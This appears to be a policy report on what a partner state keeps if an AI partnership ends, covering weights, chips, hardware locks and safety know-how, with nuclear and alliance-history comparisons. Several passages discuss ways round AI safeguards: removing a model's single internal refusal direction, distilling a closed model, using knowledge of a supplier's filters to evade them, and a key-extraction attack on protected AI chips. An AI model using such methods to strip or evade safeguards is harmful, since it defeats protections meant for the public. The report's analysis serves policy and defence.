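AI chips are useless without a model to run, and training a leading model takes scarce expertise as well as computing power. A supplier can spare its partner that work by sharing a model it has already trained. If the partnership ends, how much the partner keeps depends mostly on where the weights are stored and who controls the machines.

A model's weights take up little space. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, the largest open-weight model so far (one whose weights anyone can download). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts it at 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At four bits each, a common compressed format, they occupy 1.4 terabytes. That fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a 10-gigabit network link could transfer it in about 20 minutes. American companies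 do not publish the weights of their closed models or disclose their sizes, but any one of these models would probably fit on a drive or two.

### Four ways to share a model

| Form of access | What the partner can see and copy | What it can change | What it keeps after a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use over a network | The model's answers | Its own instructions, and sometimes a customised version that the supplier hosts | Saved answers and whatever it built with them |
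| Supplier's staff run the weights in a data centre in the partner's country | The answers, and the weights if its agents get into the machines | The same as over a network | The site, and any weights its agents have copied |
| Weights locked to approved hardware | The answers and an encrypted file | Whatever the lock permits | A working model, unless the lock needs regular renewal |
| Weights handed over | Everything in the file | Anything, including the safeguards | The whole model |

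Network access is the easiest form of sharing to end. The US government's order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic cut off every customer within about a day. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company had no way to check users' nationality in real time. A supplier that serves a partner government directly would know which accounts to close.

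The partner gives up privacy in return. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and a defence ministry may not want a foreign company to store its questions even for a day.

Network access also lets a partner copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The copy is usually weaker than the original, and the supplier can watch for the huge number of queries that distillation requires. But a partner with thousands of chips could keep a useful imitation after its access ended.

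If the supplier's staff run the model in the partner's country, the partner's data can stay there, but the weights have to be there too. Chips have to decrypt weights to use them, so a usable copy is held in the machines' memory. OpenAI's international data centre projects include sites in the UAE and Norway, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Such sites can run older models instead of a company's newest one.

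Winter-Levy describes the fear that a host government might seize a data centre if it expected a major AI breakthrough, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. For weights, secret copying is probably a greater danger than seizure. With a few minutes' warning of a seizure, a supplier could erase the encryption keys, so the host would have the chips but couldn't read the weights, whereas an employee could have copied the weights years earlier without the supplier knowing.

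Hardware locks are meant to solve this problem. The supplier encrypts the weights and sends them to the partner. Each approved chip has a secret key installed at the factory and uses it to prove that the chip is genuine and running approved software. The supplier's server then releases the decryption key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory. The partner can run the model but can't read the weights, much as some operators run Urenco's centrifuges without learning the design.

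If the chips need a new key every month, the model stops working within a month of a break with the supplier. Armed forces are unlikely to accept that, because the supplier could switch off their system during a crisis. They would prefer versions that work offline, which companies have begun to sell. In August 2025 Google put its Gemini models on general sale for customers' own data centres, including sites with no internet connection, and named Singaporean government agencies among the early users.

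An offline lock depends on the security of the chip, which the partner holds. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They then used the keys to get round the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. They needed physical access to the server, which a recipient state would have for years. A hardware lock would therefore be more reliable against a dishonest employee than against a government.

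### Why a recipient of chips and weights keeps more

Sharing model weights gives the recipient the results of years of work at once, as the teaching bomb that Khrushchev withheld from China in 1959 would have done. But a bomb design was useless without fissile material, whereas a recipient of weights needs only chips, which the same supplier may already have sold it. Eight chips of the type that G42 can buy have enough memory to hold a model the size of Kimi-K3, so 35,000 such chips could run more than 4,000 copies.

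However, model weights reveal little about how to train the next model. They do not contain the training data, the records of failed experiments or the methods used to produce them. If the alliance ended, the recipient would have a working model, but its engineers would still have to learn how to train a successor.

Chips would make that much easier. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 35,000 chips would need about 33 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which American rules once controlled a model's weights. A recipient that already had such a model could retrain it for a new purpose with perhaps a hundredth of that computation, in about eight hours. It could also use the model to write software, produce training data and build smaller models that run well on ageing chips, which would partly make up for a shortage of skilled engineers.

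A recipient with chips but no weights would need years to build a strong research team, unless it relied on open models. If it had weights but no chips, it could barely use them. A recipient with both could continue immediately without the supplier, which would have lost the leverage that comes from hosting the model.

A supplier cannot take back weights it has shared, because it can never be sure that the recipient has erased every copy. Khawam notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A supplier that gives weights to a single government also loses control, and has to rely on that government to be honest and to keep the weights secure.

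### How soon open models catch up

There is a good argument that this matters less than it seems. A model stops improving when the supplier stops sending updates, and Chinese companies publish models that are only months behind the best American ones. A recipient that changed sides could download a Chinese model for free.

If open models match a closed model *L* months after its release, and the recipient's newest weights are *a* months old at the break, those weights give it an advantage over everyone else for *L* − *a* months. If *L* is four and the weights are six months old, the recipient could already download an open model as good as the one it keeps. Even a new model handed over on the day of the break would give it an advantage for only *L* months.

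Researchers have measured *L* in several ways. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks it on a general index that combines many benchmarks and, separately, on cyber skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different general index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks with those on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
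|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | The open GLM-5.2 and the closed GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public tests or accidentally train it on the questions. Results that companies report for their own models need similar caution. Within weeks of Claude Fable 5's release, Moonshot's Kimi-K3 beat it on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but Moonshot chose which ones to publish.

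When progress is fast, a gap of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a model from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 had already reached 60. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A cautious assessor might use ten months for *L*.

Even ten months is short compared with the nuclear cases, where the breaks with China and Iran came years after the aid began. If a partner received one model and broke away three years later, the weights would almost certainly be less valuable than those anyone could then download for free. The argument about open models therefore largely holds for models already on general sale. A supplier worried about a break years away should worry more about chips, which have no free equivalent.

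The argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. They could stop for commercial reasons or on Beijing's orders. If some of their progress comes from distilling American models, better defences against distillation would also widen the gap. The supplier should not expect much gratitude or influence in return for weights that add little to what the partner could download.

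### Where a few months matter

Cyber attack is the clearest exception. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models because they are so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A flaw that nobody else has noticed stays useful until someone fixes it. A recipient with a six-month lead could therefore collect flaws that it could still exploit long after open models had caught up. If the recipient held the weights, the supplier could not see it doing so.

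Open models can already do some serious damage, however. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the Chinese open model GLM 5.3 had written working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Those fixes showed where the flaws were, so the result is weaker evidence that the model can find unknown flaws, which is harder. Even so, the result means that withholding American weights would not keep a hostile state from using AI to attack software.

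None of the estimates above measures help with biological weapons. A government that wanted such weapons could employ its own biologists, so an AI model would probably help it less than it would help a small group with little training. The main biological danger in sharing weights is therefore a leak to such a group, which could remove the model's safeguards but would still need a laboratory.

Models that are not publicly available are the hardest case. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, about two months before it publicly released Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards. A state that receives a model's weights before public release gains those months as well as the time open models then take to catch up. If the model is good at AI research, the recipient could also use that time to improve on it.

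Keeping a copy of the weights in a partner's data centre adds little risk of theft if a rival's spies can already steal them from the developer. If they can't, the partner's data centre may be the easiest place to steal them. Winter-Levy reports the view that the Gulf states are more hospitable to Chinese espionage than America's Western allies are, and far behind them in guarding against disloyal employees. Theft matters most for unreleased models, because an older model would give a thief little advantage over models that anyone can download for free.

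### Allied access to restricted models

The recent offers to allied governments appear to have been for use over a network, without any transfer of weights. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that at first only the American and British governments and about 50 mostly American companies and organisations had Mythos Preview. In April, Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) reported that the White House opposed a plan to add roughly 70 more.

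Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) describes a larger expansion on 2 June, to organisations in 15 countries. The expansion included the Australian government. Anthropic also offered access to the European Union after weeks of negotiation. Chatham House reports that the EU lost it days later because of the June order.

After the order, two American firms, Dragos and Cisco, said they still had the earlier Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Foreign partners had to wait for Mythos 5 even after the government withdrew the order on 30 June. MLex (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 was cleared for American organisations and that the company would coordinate wider access with the government.

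Allies could do little about this. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of AI hardware and critical minerals, while Washington was restricting the EU's access to the models. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that trusted partners should help set controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". At the G7, governments discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced models.

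Being able to cut off access to a model protects a supplier if it falls out with an ally, but it also gives allies a reason to want a model the supplier cannot cut off. After June 2026, an ally that depended on an American model for cyber defence had good reason to ask for the weights, or to keep a Chinese open model in reserve.

### Legal control of weights

The United States has adopted one standing control on model weights but never enforced it. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that officials would normally have refused licences for recipients based outside the United States and 18 allies. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained on American chips.

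Companies from the United States and those allies could store weights in any country that was not under an arms embargo, if the site met security standards. An American company could therefore have run a leading model in the UAE, but G42 would probably not have received the weights. The rule limited who held the weights, but it would have done less to stop a host government determined to seize or copy them.

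The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule exempted open models and closed models weaker than the best open one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips deleted the legal category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes, without replacing it.

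The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic came in between, in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented in two ways. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had also never treated use of a model over a network as an export, and had taken the opposite view in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The department relied partly on a power to stop exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person in the world.

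An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the measure and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). By then, the department had withdrawn the controls after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as an evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The withdrawal may make the lawsuit moot.

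The November rule did not settle whether use of a model over a network is an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule narrows the old position without overturning it. It does not restrict a friendly government's use of an American model. The department could, at short notice, send another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Without such a letter, American export law appears to have no special rule for giving a friendly state the weights of a leading model, even though the supplier cannot take back weights the way it can cancel a subscription.

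## Sharing safety know-how

A government that would refuse to give a partner chips or model weights might still help the partner make its AI systems safe, because an accident or a theft in one country can hurt others. But people who learn to make a system safe may also learn to make it more capable, and a supplier cannot take back what it has taught, just as it cannot take back a copy of a model.

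The United States faced this problem with devices that stop nuclear weapons from exploding by accident or without permission. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines four decisions about sharing them. The United States shared with the Soviet Union (1961–1963) and Russia (1994–2007) but refused China (1990–1999) and Pakistan (1998–2003).

### Permissive action links

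A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps anyone from arming it without the right code. In the 1950s most American weapons had no such lock, so an officer who held a weapon could, in practice, use it. Some of these weapons were in West Germany and Turkey, and American officials feared that a host government might take control of them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President John F. Kennedy's decision to buy locks for all weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

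Some early locks were simple combination locks that blocked a circuit or a moving part. Modern ones encrypt information that the weapon needs to fire, and they disable the weapon after several wrong codes. They sit deep inside the weapon, so a thief would struggle to bypass one without wrecking the bomb.

Such a lock can keep working after a political break. When the Soviet Union dissolved, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile, but Russia controlled the codes. Ukrainian engineers might eventually have replaced the locks, but Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons.

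Ding's argument depends on the difference between simple and complex locks. A lecturer can explain a combination lock without revealing anything about the bomb it secures. To fit a modern lock to another country's warhead, engineers have to know how the warhead fires and which parts the lock must interrupt. Much of this is tacit knowledge, so the two sides have to work together closely, as Soviet specialists did with Chinese colleagues in the 1950s. During that work, a careless answer could give away a weapon design.

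Ding therefore expects governments to share simple safety devices even with enemies, but complex ones only if the scientists on both sides already trust each other. In the Asia Experts Forum interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he says technical cooperation is "crucial to building the trust for scientists to transfer tacit knowledge".

### The four decisions

In December 1962 the Kennedy administration told the Soviet Union about its first nuclear weapon locks without sending anyone to Moscow. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives two reasons why the United States could share them. Both sides gained from preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough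 to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

By 1994 the technology was far more complex, but American and Russian scientists knew each other. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, they had measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. After the Soviet Union dissolved, the American weapons laboratories began working directly with the Russian ones. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange information on warhead safety and security.

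China had asked for help with permissive action links years before the period Ding studies. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's test site in the early 1980s and took the request back to Washington. The Department of Energy replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

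That reason looks weak. The treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make or control them, but it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China tested one before 1967. When China asked again in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it thought the answers would reveal too much about American weapon designs. Ding's theory emphasises this danger.

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, hoped to work up gradually to cooperation with China on weapon safety. He and his colleagues had concluded that Chinese warheads were apparently not "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point in the conventional explosive could have set off a nuclear explosion. After visiting China's weapons laboratories in October 1994, he recommended starting with ordinary scientific research to build trust. The State Department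 instead limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguards, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. Hecker writes that Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists in the process. The programme collapsed in 1999, after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs.

Under the treaty, Pakistan still counts as a state without nuclear weapons despite its 1998 tests, so the legal objection was stronger here. Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden kill switch. From 2001 the United States spent about $100 million on other protection for Pakistan's arsenal, including helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training. American officials believe Pakistan later developed its own locks.

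### Trust, politics or proliferation?

There are two alternatives to Ding's explanation. A government may withhold safety technology because helping a rival would hurt it politically at home, or because it fears that the help will encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell from the cases which explanation is right because they differ in several ways at once.

| Recipient | Technology | Political relations | Ties between scientists | American decision |
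|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple | Hostile | Few | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Mixed, then worse | Growing, but restricted | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Poor until 2001, then close | Few | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Friendly, then cooler | Strong | Shared |

Hostility alone does not prevent sharing, since McNaughton spoke to the Soviets only two months after the Cuban missile crisis. But his speech did the administration little political harm, and the administration might not have dared to send weapons engineers to Moscow that winter. Fear of proliferation explains the Pakistani case about as well as Ding's theory does, because Pakistan had just tested weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and A. Q. Khan was selling its centrifuge technology.

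For complex technology, trust between scientists coincided with better political relations. There is no case in which scientists trusted each other while their governments were enemies. The closest case is Russia after about 1999, when cooperation continued despite disputes over Kosovo and Iraq. Russia also had an advanced arsenal, so it would have learned less from a leaked American design than China or Pakistan would have.

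Hecker's account suggests that politics can affect whether scientists trust each other. Chinese and American weapons scientists had been visiting each other for more than a decade, and the Chinese had been remarkably open with their visitors. American officials then restricted the contacts because most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. If trust was missing by 1999, the American government's caution was partly responsible. Ding is probably right that sharing complex safety technology requires trust, but governments largely decide whether their scientists can build that trust.

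### What China kept

American help with China's nuclear safeguards is a close precedent for giving safety know-how to a state that later becomes a rival. From 1984, American laboratories taught Chinese scientists to measure, count and guard nuclear material. By July 1994, five of these scientists had completed long visits to the Los Alamos or Brookhaven laboratories, and Hecker credits them with founding China's safeguards system. They first applied it to the country's two nuclear power plants. On his first visit in 1994, Hecker found safety and security at the main civilian nuclear institute "lax or non-existent". After about 40 visits to China, he reports a dramatic improvement.

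China kept all of this when relations worsened. In 2016 the two countries opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. What China kept helps it notice if someone steals plutonium but does almost nothing to improve a warhead.

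The United States also learned from these visits. Agnew brought rock samples home from the Chinese test site for Los Alamos to analyse. Three of the five Americans who toured the site in 1990 worked in foreign intelligence analysis. Hecker has an obvious interest in defending this cooperation, since he ran the laboratory at the centre of the Cox accusations. But his evidence on safeguards is stronger than his general view that cooperation made China a more responsible nuclear power, because a visitor can see whether an institute guards its material better than before.

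An episode from October 1994 supports the sceptics. Hecker's Chinese hosts told him that China needed a few more nuclear tests to make its weapons safer, and they conducted one that week without telling him. Hecker cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which found that the test was meant to prove the principles of a new generation of warheads, a step towards missiles that carry several warheads each. China did demonstrate a safer explosive in July 1996, so the safety claim was partly true. A supplier that agreed to help with safety would have found it hard to tell whether it was also helping to develop new warheads.

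### What each kind of AI safety help gives away

Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers when rivals work together on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judge ways of verifying claims about AI systems and common protocols, such as reporting standards, to be less risky than the other areas. They find shared infrastructure and evaluation harder.

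Verification might mean checking how much computing power a company used to train a model. Inspectors in a data centre could also notice other things, such as its security systems. The parties can reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand what the inspectors may see, as the Open Skies Treaty did by setting the resolution of the sensors on surveillance flights. They can also write the checking software in the open, so that either side can look for backdoors. This would also help with suspicions like Pakistan's.

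An assessor has the slightly different question of what a partner would keep if it changed sides, because by then it would have had years of friendly access.

**Incident reporting** reveals the least. Two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident, and on who should hear about it, without describing how anyone builds a model. The reports need more care, because others can use an account of how someone tricked a model to do the same until the developer fixes the flaw. If the partnership ended, the partner would still have the old reports, but most of the flaws in them would probably no longer exist.

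**Standards for protecting model weights** are fairly safe to share. Countries already use common international standards for encryption equipment while keeping their own designs secret. However, the supplier should not explain how its own companies guard their models, because the partner could use that knowledge to steal them. Learning to secure its data centres would help the partner protect any of the supplier's weights in its country from theft while the partnership lasted, but it would also make the partner harder for the supplier to spy on if the partnership ended.

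**Evaluation methods** vary much more in how much they reveal. A partner learns little from a shared set of test questions about false or biased answers. Tests of whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons may contain secrets about those weapons. To learn the worst that a model can do, testers also use elicitation, a set of techniques for drawing out its best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" was once such a technique, and developers later built it into their products. A partner would keep every technique it learned and could use them to get better performance from its own models.

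A partner can learn even from test results. In the early 1970s, American scientists helped France with its nuclear weapons through "negative guidance", in which the French described their work and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. An institute that repeatedly tests a partner's models and explains why they fail gives similar help.

**Safeguards against misuse** include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering users' questions and the model's answers. A government that learned to build a filter for questions about nerve agents could also build one for questions about a protest. It would also understand the supplier's filters better, which would help it get past them. The supplier can limit this second danger by teaching the general method and withholding the examples it uses to train its own filters.

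**Interpretability** is the study of a model's internal calculations to learn how it reaches its answers. It might expose a model that is deceiving its users, but it can also help people disable safeguards. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that in each of 13 open models, a single pattern of internal activity made the model refuse harmful requests. When the researchers removed the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing. A partner with the supplier's weights could do the same, although ordinary retraining also removes safeguards cheaply. It is less clear how much interpretability helps engineers build more capable models.

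**Training methods that improve both safety and usefulness** would strengthen the partner most. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main model is adjusted to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

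Instructions for this method have been public for years, so a partner would gain mainly by working beside engineers who know which data to collect and how to stop the model from learning to please its raters with bad answers. The partner would keep that skill if the partnership ended and could apply it to every later model. Nuclear locks differ because a better lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

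### Objections to sorting by risk

Protocols rank well in Bucknall and colleagues' paper largely because they record what all the parties already know, so sharing them reveals little. The ranking leaves out benefits, as the paper acknowledges, so an assessor cannot use it to decide whether a riskier exchange is worth making. Joint testing might reveal more than a reporting standard but also prevent far more harm.

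The categories are also broad. Evaluation includes both writing a benchmark together and letting a partner's staff probe an unreleased model, and the second exposes much more. Ding distinguishes between help that a supplier can send as a document and help that requires its experts to work with the partner's for months. For a particular proposal, that distinction is often more useful than the name of the research area.

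Another objection is that governments control little of this knowledge. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers. Anyone can already read published methods, so a supplier can only choose whether to share unpublished results and its experts' time.

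### Official cooperation so far

National AI institutes have mostly worked with allies. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. An international network of institutes, which does not include China, ran a pilot exercise that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with software from Britain and Singapore. Because the model is open, the participants could practise together without seeing anyone's secrets. If Ding is right about trust, modest exercises like this one are useful preparation for more sensitive work.

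Contacts between the American and Chinese governments have been much more limited. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a separate channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement in English still calls it AI.

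Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, connects the channel with a near miss that CNN had revealed days earlier. In the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. Aircraft were airborne and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst realised the report was baseless. Neither government has said that this incident led to the agreement. According to Huxiu, the two governments had agreed to hold the dialogue in Shenzhen in November, but in late September the channel was still only a concept, and they had not agreed who would decide what counts as a serious threat to national security.

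An incident channel carries warnings, so it transfers almost no capability. Its main danger is that one side might use it to mislead the other during a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. American and Russian weapons scientists were already in the habit of talking when they began to work on warhead safety in 1994.

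### When a rival's safety helps the supplier

Agnew thought it short-sighted to deny China permissive action links. He believed that preventing unauthorised use mattered most, whoever owned the weapon, and he said the same of India, Pakistan and Iran. The argument also applies to AI when the damage would cross borders. If criminals stole a powerful model from a Chinese company, or a faulty Chinese military system mistook an American ship for an attacker, Americans would suffer too.

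The argument against sharing is that safer systems are easier to deploy. Permissive action links made American weapons in Europe safer, but they also let the United States spread those weapons more widely without losing control of them. Hecker and his colleagues found that China relied more on strict procedures than on weapon design to keep its weapons safe. It long stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which is safe but slows a launch. Better locks and safer explosives might have let China keep more weapons ready to fire.

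Armed forces could face the same choice with AI. A defence ministry that does not trust a targeting system may keep it out of combat. If a supplier taught the ministry to make the system reliable, the ministry would no longer have that reason to wait. But if the ministry intended to use the system anyway, the same lessons would reduce mistakes and make the supplier safer.

An assessor can check whether poor reliability is holding a partner back. It is if the partner has repeatedly delayed a military system because it fails tests, but not if the partner has already fielded an unreliable one. Help with protecting model weights from theft, or with blocking requests for help making biological weapons, raises this problem much less, because it protects outsiders without making the partner's weapons more dependable.

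## Estimating the chance and cost of a partner changing sides

A partner that keeps chips, weights or skills after a break may use them against the supplier, so the supplier needs some idea of how likely a break is. Nobody can forecast one partner's politics with much confidence, but scholars have studied hundreds of past military alliances and recorded how often they failed and what had changed beforehand.

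### How alliances end

The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project (ATOP) records the terms of military alliances that states signed between 1815 and 2018. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) uses an earlier version to follow 304 two-country alliances from 1816 to 2001. It classes an alliance as violated if a member breaks a major promise or leaves early, and as renegotiated if the members replace their main military obligations with different ones.

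| How the alliance ended | Number | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| A member violated it | 105 | 8.8 |
| The members renegotiated it | 75 | 14.3 |
| It ran its agreed term | 47 | 7.9 |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11.2 |
| Still in force in 2001, or replaced on the same terms | 44 | not counted |

Their statistical analysis covers 3,878 alliance-years (one alliance observed for one year). Dividing the 105 violations by that total gives a rate of about 2.7 per cent a year, and adding the renegotiations raises it to 4.6 per cent. Both rates are slightly too high, because the 3,878 alliance-years leave out 15 of the 304 alliances. Only about half of the renegotiations produced a weaker agreement, so 2.7 per cent is the better starting point.

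Even that probably overstates the chance that a partner becomes an enemy, because most states that let an ally down do not go on to threaten it. Of the 18 pairs of supplier and recipient in the earlier table of nuclear recipients, three became rivals. If the pairs lasted 40 years on average, that is about 0.4 per cent a year.

An alliance can also remain legally in force long after it has ended in practice. The Soviet Union and China signed a treaty of alliance in 1950 that did not expire until 1980, eleven years after their troops fought on the Ussuri River.

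A supplier that is counting on its partner in a war should be more cautious. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* estimates that, over two centuries, members violated about one-third of the alliances tested by war. Reliability was lower after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, although a few closely related cases account for much of that drop.

Leeds and Savun excluded alliances with more than two members, such as NATO, which no state has ever left. They also excluded partnerships without a written military commitment. A rate of 2.7 per cent is probably too high for a NATO member and may be too low for a partner with no treaty.

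### Changes that raise the risk

States form alliances because the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks, so Leeds and Savun expected alliances to fail when conditions had changed since the signing. They tested four such changes. The violation column in the table below comes from their published coefficients.

| Change affecting either member | Added risk of any early end | Added risk of violation |
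|---|---|---|
| Its share of world power moved by more than 10% | 88% | 154% |
| Its political system changed noticeably | 53% | 76% |
| The outside threat to it fell by more than 30% | 62% | 37%, not statistically significant |
| It formed a new alliance with another state | 226% | 119% |

The power result holds whether the member grew stronger or weaker, because a weaker ally is less useful and a stronger one needs less help. The result on threats is shakier, because it reaches statistical significance only when the cut-off is near 30 per cent. If it is right, it matters in the Gulf, because the fight against Iran is one of Washington's stated reasons for favouring the UAE, and a much weaker Iran would remove part of that reason.

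The study did not test the effect of a new threat. A threat to both members should keep them allied. If only one feels threatened, it may look for another protector, which would appear in the data as a new outside alliance.

Some alliances had a lower risk of violation from the start. The risk was 59 per cent lower when a major power was allied with a minor one. These unequal alliances made up nearly half the data. Assuming they made up exactly half, the overall rate of 2.7 per cent a year implies a rate of roughly 1.5 per cent for them and 3.7 per cent for the rest. Each democratic member lowered the risk by about 55 per cent, and promises of non-military cooperation, such as trade, lowered it by 62 per cent.

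Each step up the two scholars' three-level scale of peacetime military coordination roughly doubled the risk of violation, although they had expected closer coordination to lower it. They have no firm explanation but suggest that ambitious schemes may collapse early in disputes over how to carry them out, as a planned merger of the Syrian and Libyan armed forces did after 1980. A supplier therefore should not assume that placing its engineers in a partner's ministries will keep the partner loyal.

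A change of leader can matter even if the political system stays the same. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined alliances between 1919 and 2001 and identified new leaders who drew their support from different groups in society than their predecessors had. Such changes were associated with decisions to leave alliances early in non-democratic states, but had no effect in democracies. For a monarchy or a one-party state, an assessor should therefore ask who would succeed the present ruler and whose backing that person would need.

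### Revolution, hedging and breaks begun by the supplier

A revolution gives the supplier the least time to react. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a prerevolutionary situation, and the Shah fled five months later. A supplier can protect itself against such a sudden break only by limiting what the partner could use on its own.

Hedging is slower, because a state that hedges keeps useful ties with both rival powers so that it never depends on only one. Winter-Levy describes the competition for such "swing states" and gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which was seeking American chips when it invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu. The supplier usually has time to react to hedging. After Turkey took delivery of a Russian air-defence system in 2019, the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme before any of the aircraft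 reached the country.

Most partners that hedge never change sides, but some do. Egypt, which the Soviet Union had armed for years, expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers in 1972 and cancelled its friendship treaty with Moscow in 1976. It later provided the United States with several of its Soviet-built MiG-23 fighters to study.

The supplier, too, may change course. For most violations, Leeds and Savun could not tell which member was responsible, because each side blames the other. Their 2.7 per cent therefore includes breaks that a supplier began.

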